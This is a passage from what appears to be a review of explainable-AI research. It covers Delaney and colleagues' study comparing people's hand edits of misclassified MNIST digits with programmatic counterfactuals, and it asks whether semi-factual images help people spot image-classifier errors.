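These experiments mostly used numbers and words, and the few tests of counterfactual images provide much weaker evidence. Delaney and colleagues describe one with 26 participants, in which people who saw the regions that distinguished two classes of bird were right 77.8% of the time, against 71.1% for those given no explanation. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In another test, the result for experts came from two people per method, who each judged five images.

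Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the counterfactuals themselves. They showed 42 computer science students 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified. Each student saw the network's label and the correct one, for example a 5 that had been labelled as a 3. The student then drew or erased parts of the digit to help the network label it correctly.

The researchers compared these edits with counterfactuals from four programs. Min-Edit searches for the smallest change, Revise changes the image through a generative model, and CEM and Proto-CF are two of the methods that Kenny and Keane compared with PIECE.

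People made larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM and Proto-CF did, but not larger than Revise did. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Their edits were smaller than the other students', but still larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM and Proto-CF.

People's edits also produced clearer examples of the correct class than the programs' edits did. When the researchers switched off random parts of the network, its average confidence in the correct class was 0.94 for people's edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the programs'. Revise scored lowest, although it changed the images at least as much as people did. So it mattered whether a change made the digit more recognizable, as well as how large the change was. People and programs differed less on other measures of how well the images fit the data, and Revise did best on one of them.

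A pilot study with five students and 30 simple drawings gives examples of such changes. The network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the programs that produced an answer made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical members of the other class, but the experiment does not quite show this because the students corrected the image rather than choosing between explanations. Drawing an unmistakable 5 is the safest correction for someone who does not know where the decision boundary is. A pen also can't spread a faint change over hundreds of pixels as Min-Edit can, so some of the difference may come from the drawing tool.

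The comparison used the average of all the edits people made to each digit. Averaging can't have made these edits look larger, since the average image is never farther from the original than the individual edits are on average. It may have made them look more typical, because individual quirks partly cancel out.

The result seems to conflict with the Alien Zoo, where the smallest changes worked best. But small changes may be invisible in an image, though they are easy to read in a list of plants. Keeping counterfactuals close to the original may therefore suit tables better than images. PIECE already makes its images more typical of the other class, but the comparison of four programs did not include it.

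### Do semi-factual images help people catch errors?

A non-exhaustive search found no experiments on whether semi-factuals help people spot an image classifier's mistakes. The tests of semi-factuals described here used loans and a grid game, and the psychological experiments used stories. In all of them, people had no independent way to see that an answer was wrong.

People can often judge images for themselves, which might reverse the effect. Suppose a network misclassifies an 8 as a 3, and a program makes the image look even more like an 8 but stops while the network still classifies it as a 3. Someone who reads digits would probably find the mistake more obvious in the new image. The "even if" explanation would then make the decision look worse instead of beyond challenge.

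But the program would need the correct label to aim at an 8, as PIECE does. Semi-factuals might also make people doubt right answers. When a correctly classified 9 is changed to look more like a 4 and the network still labels it a 9, that label can look like an error. People who saw such images might reject more wrong answers only because they had become more suspicious of every answer.
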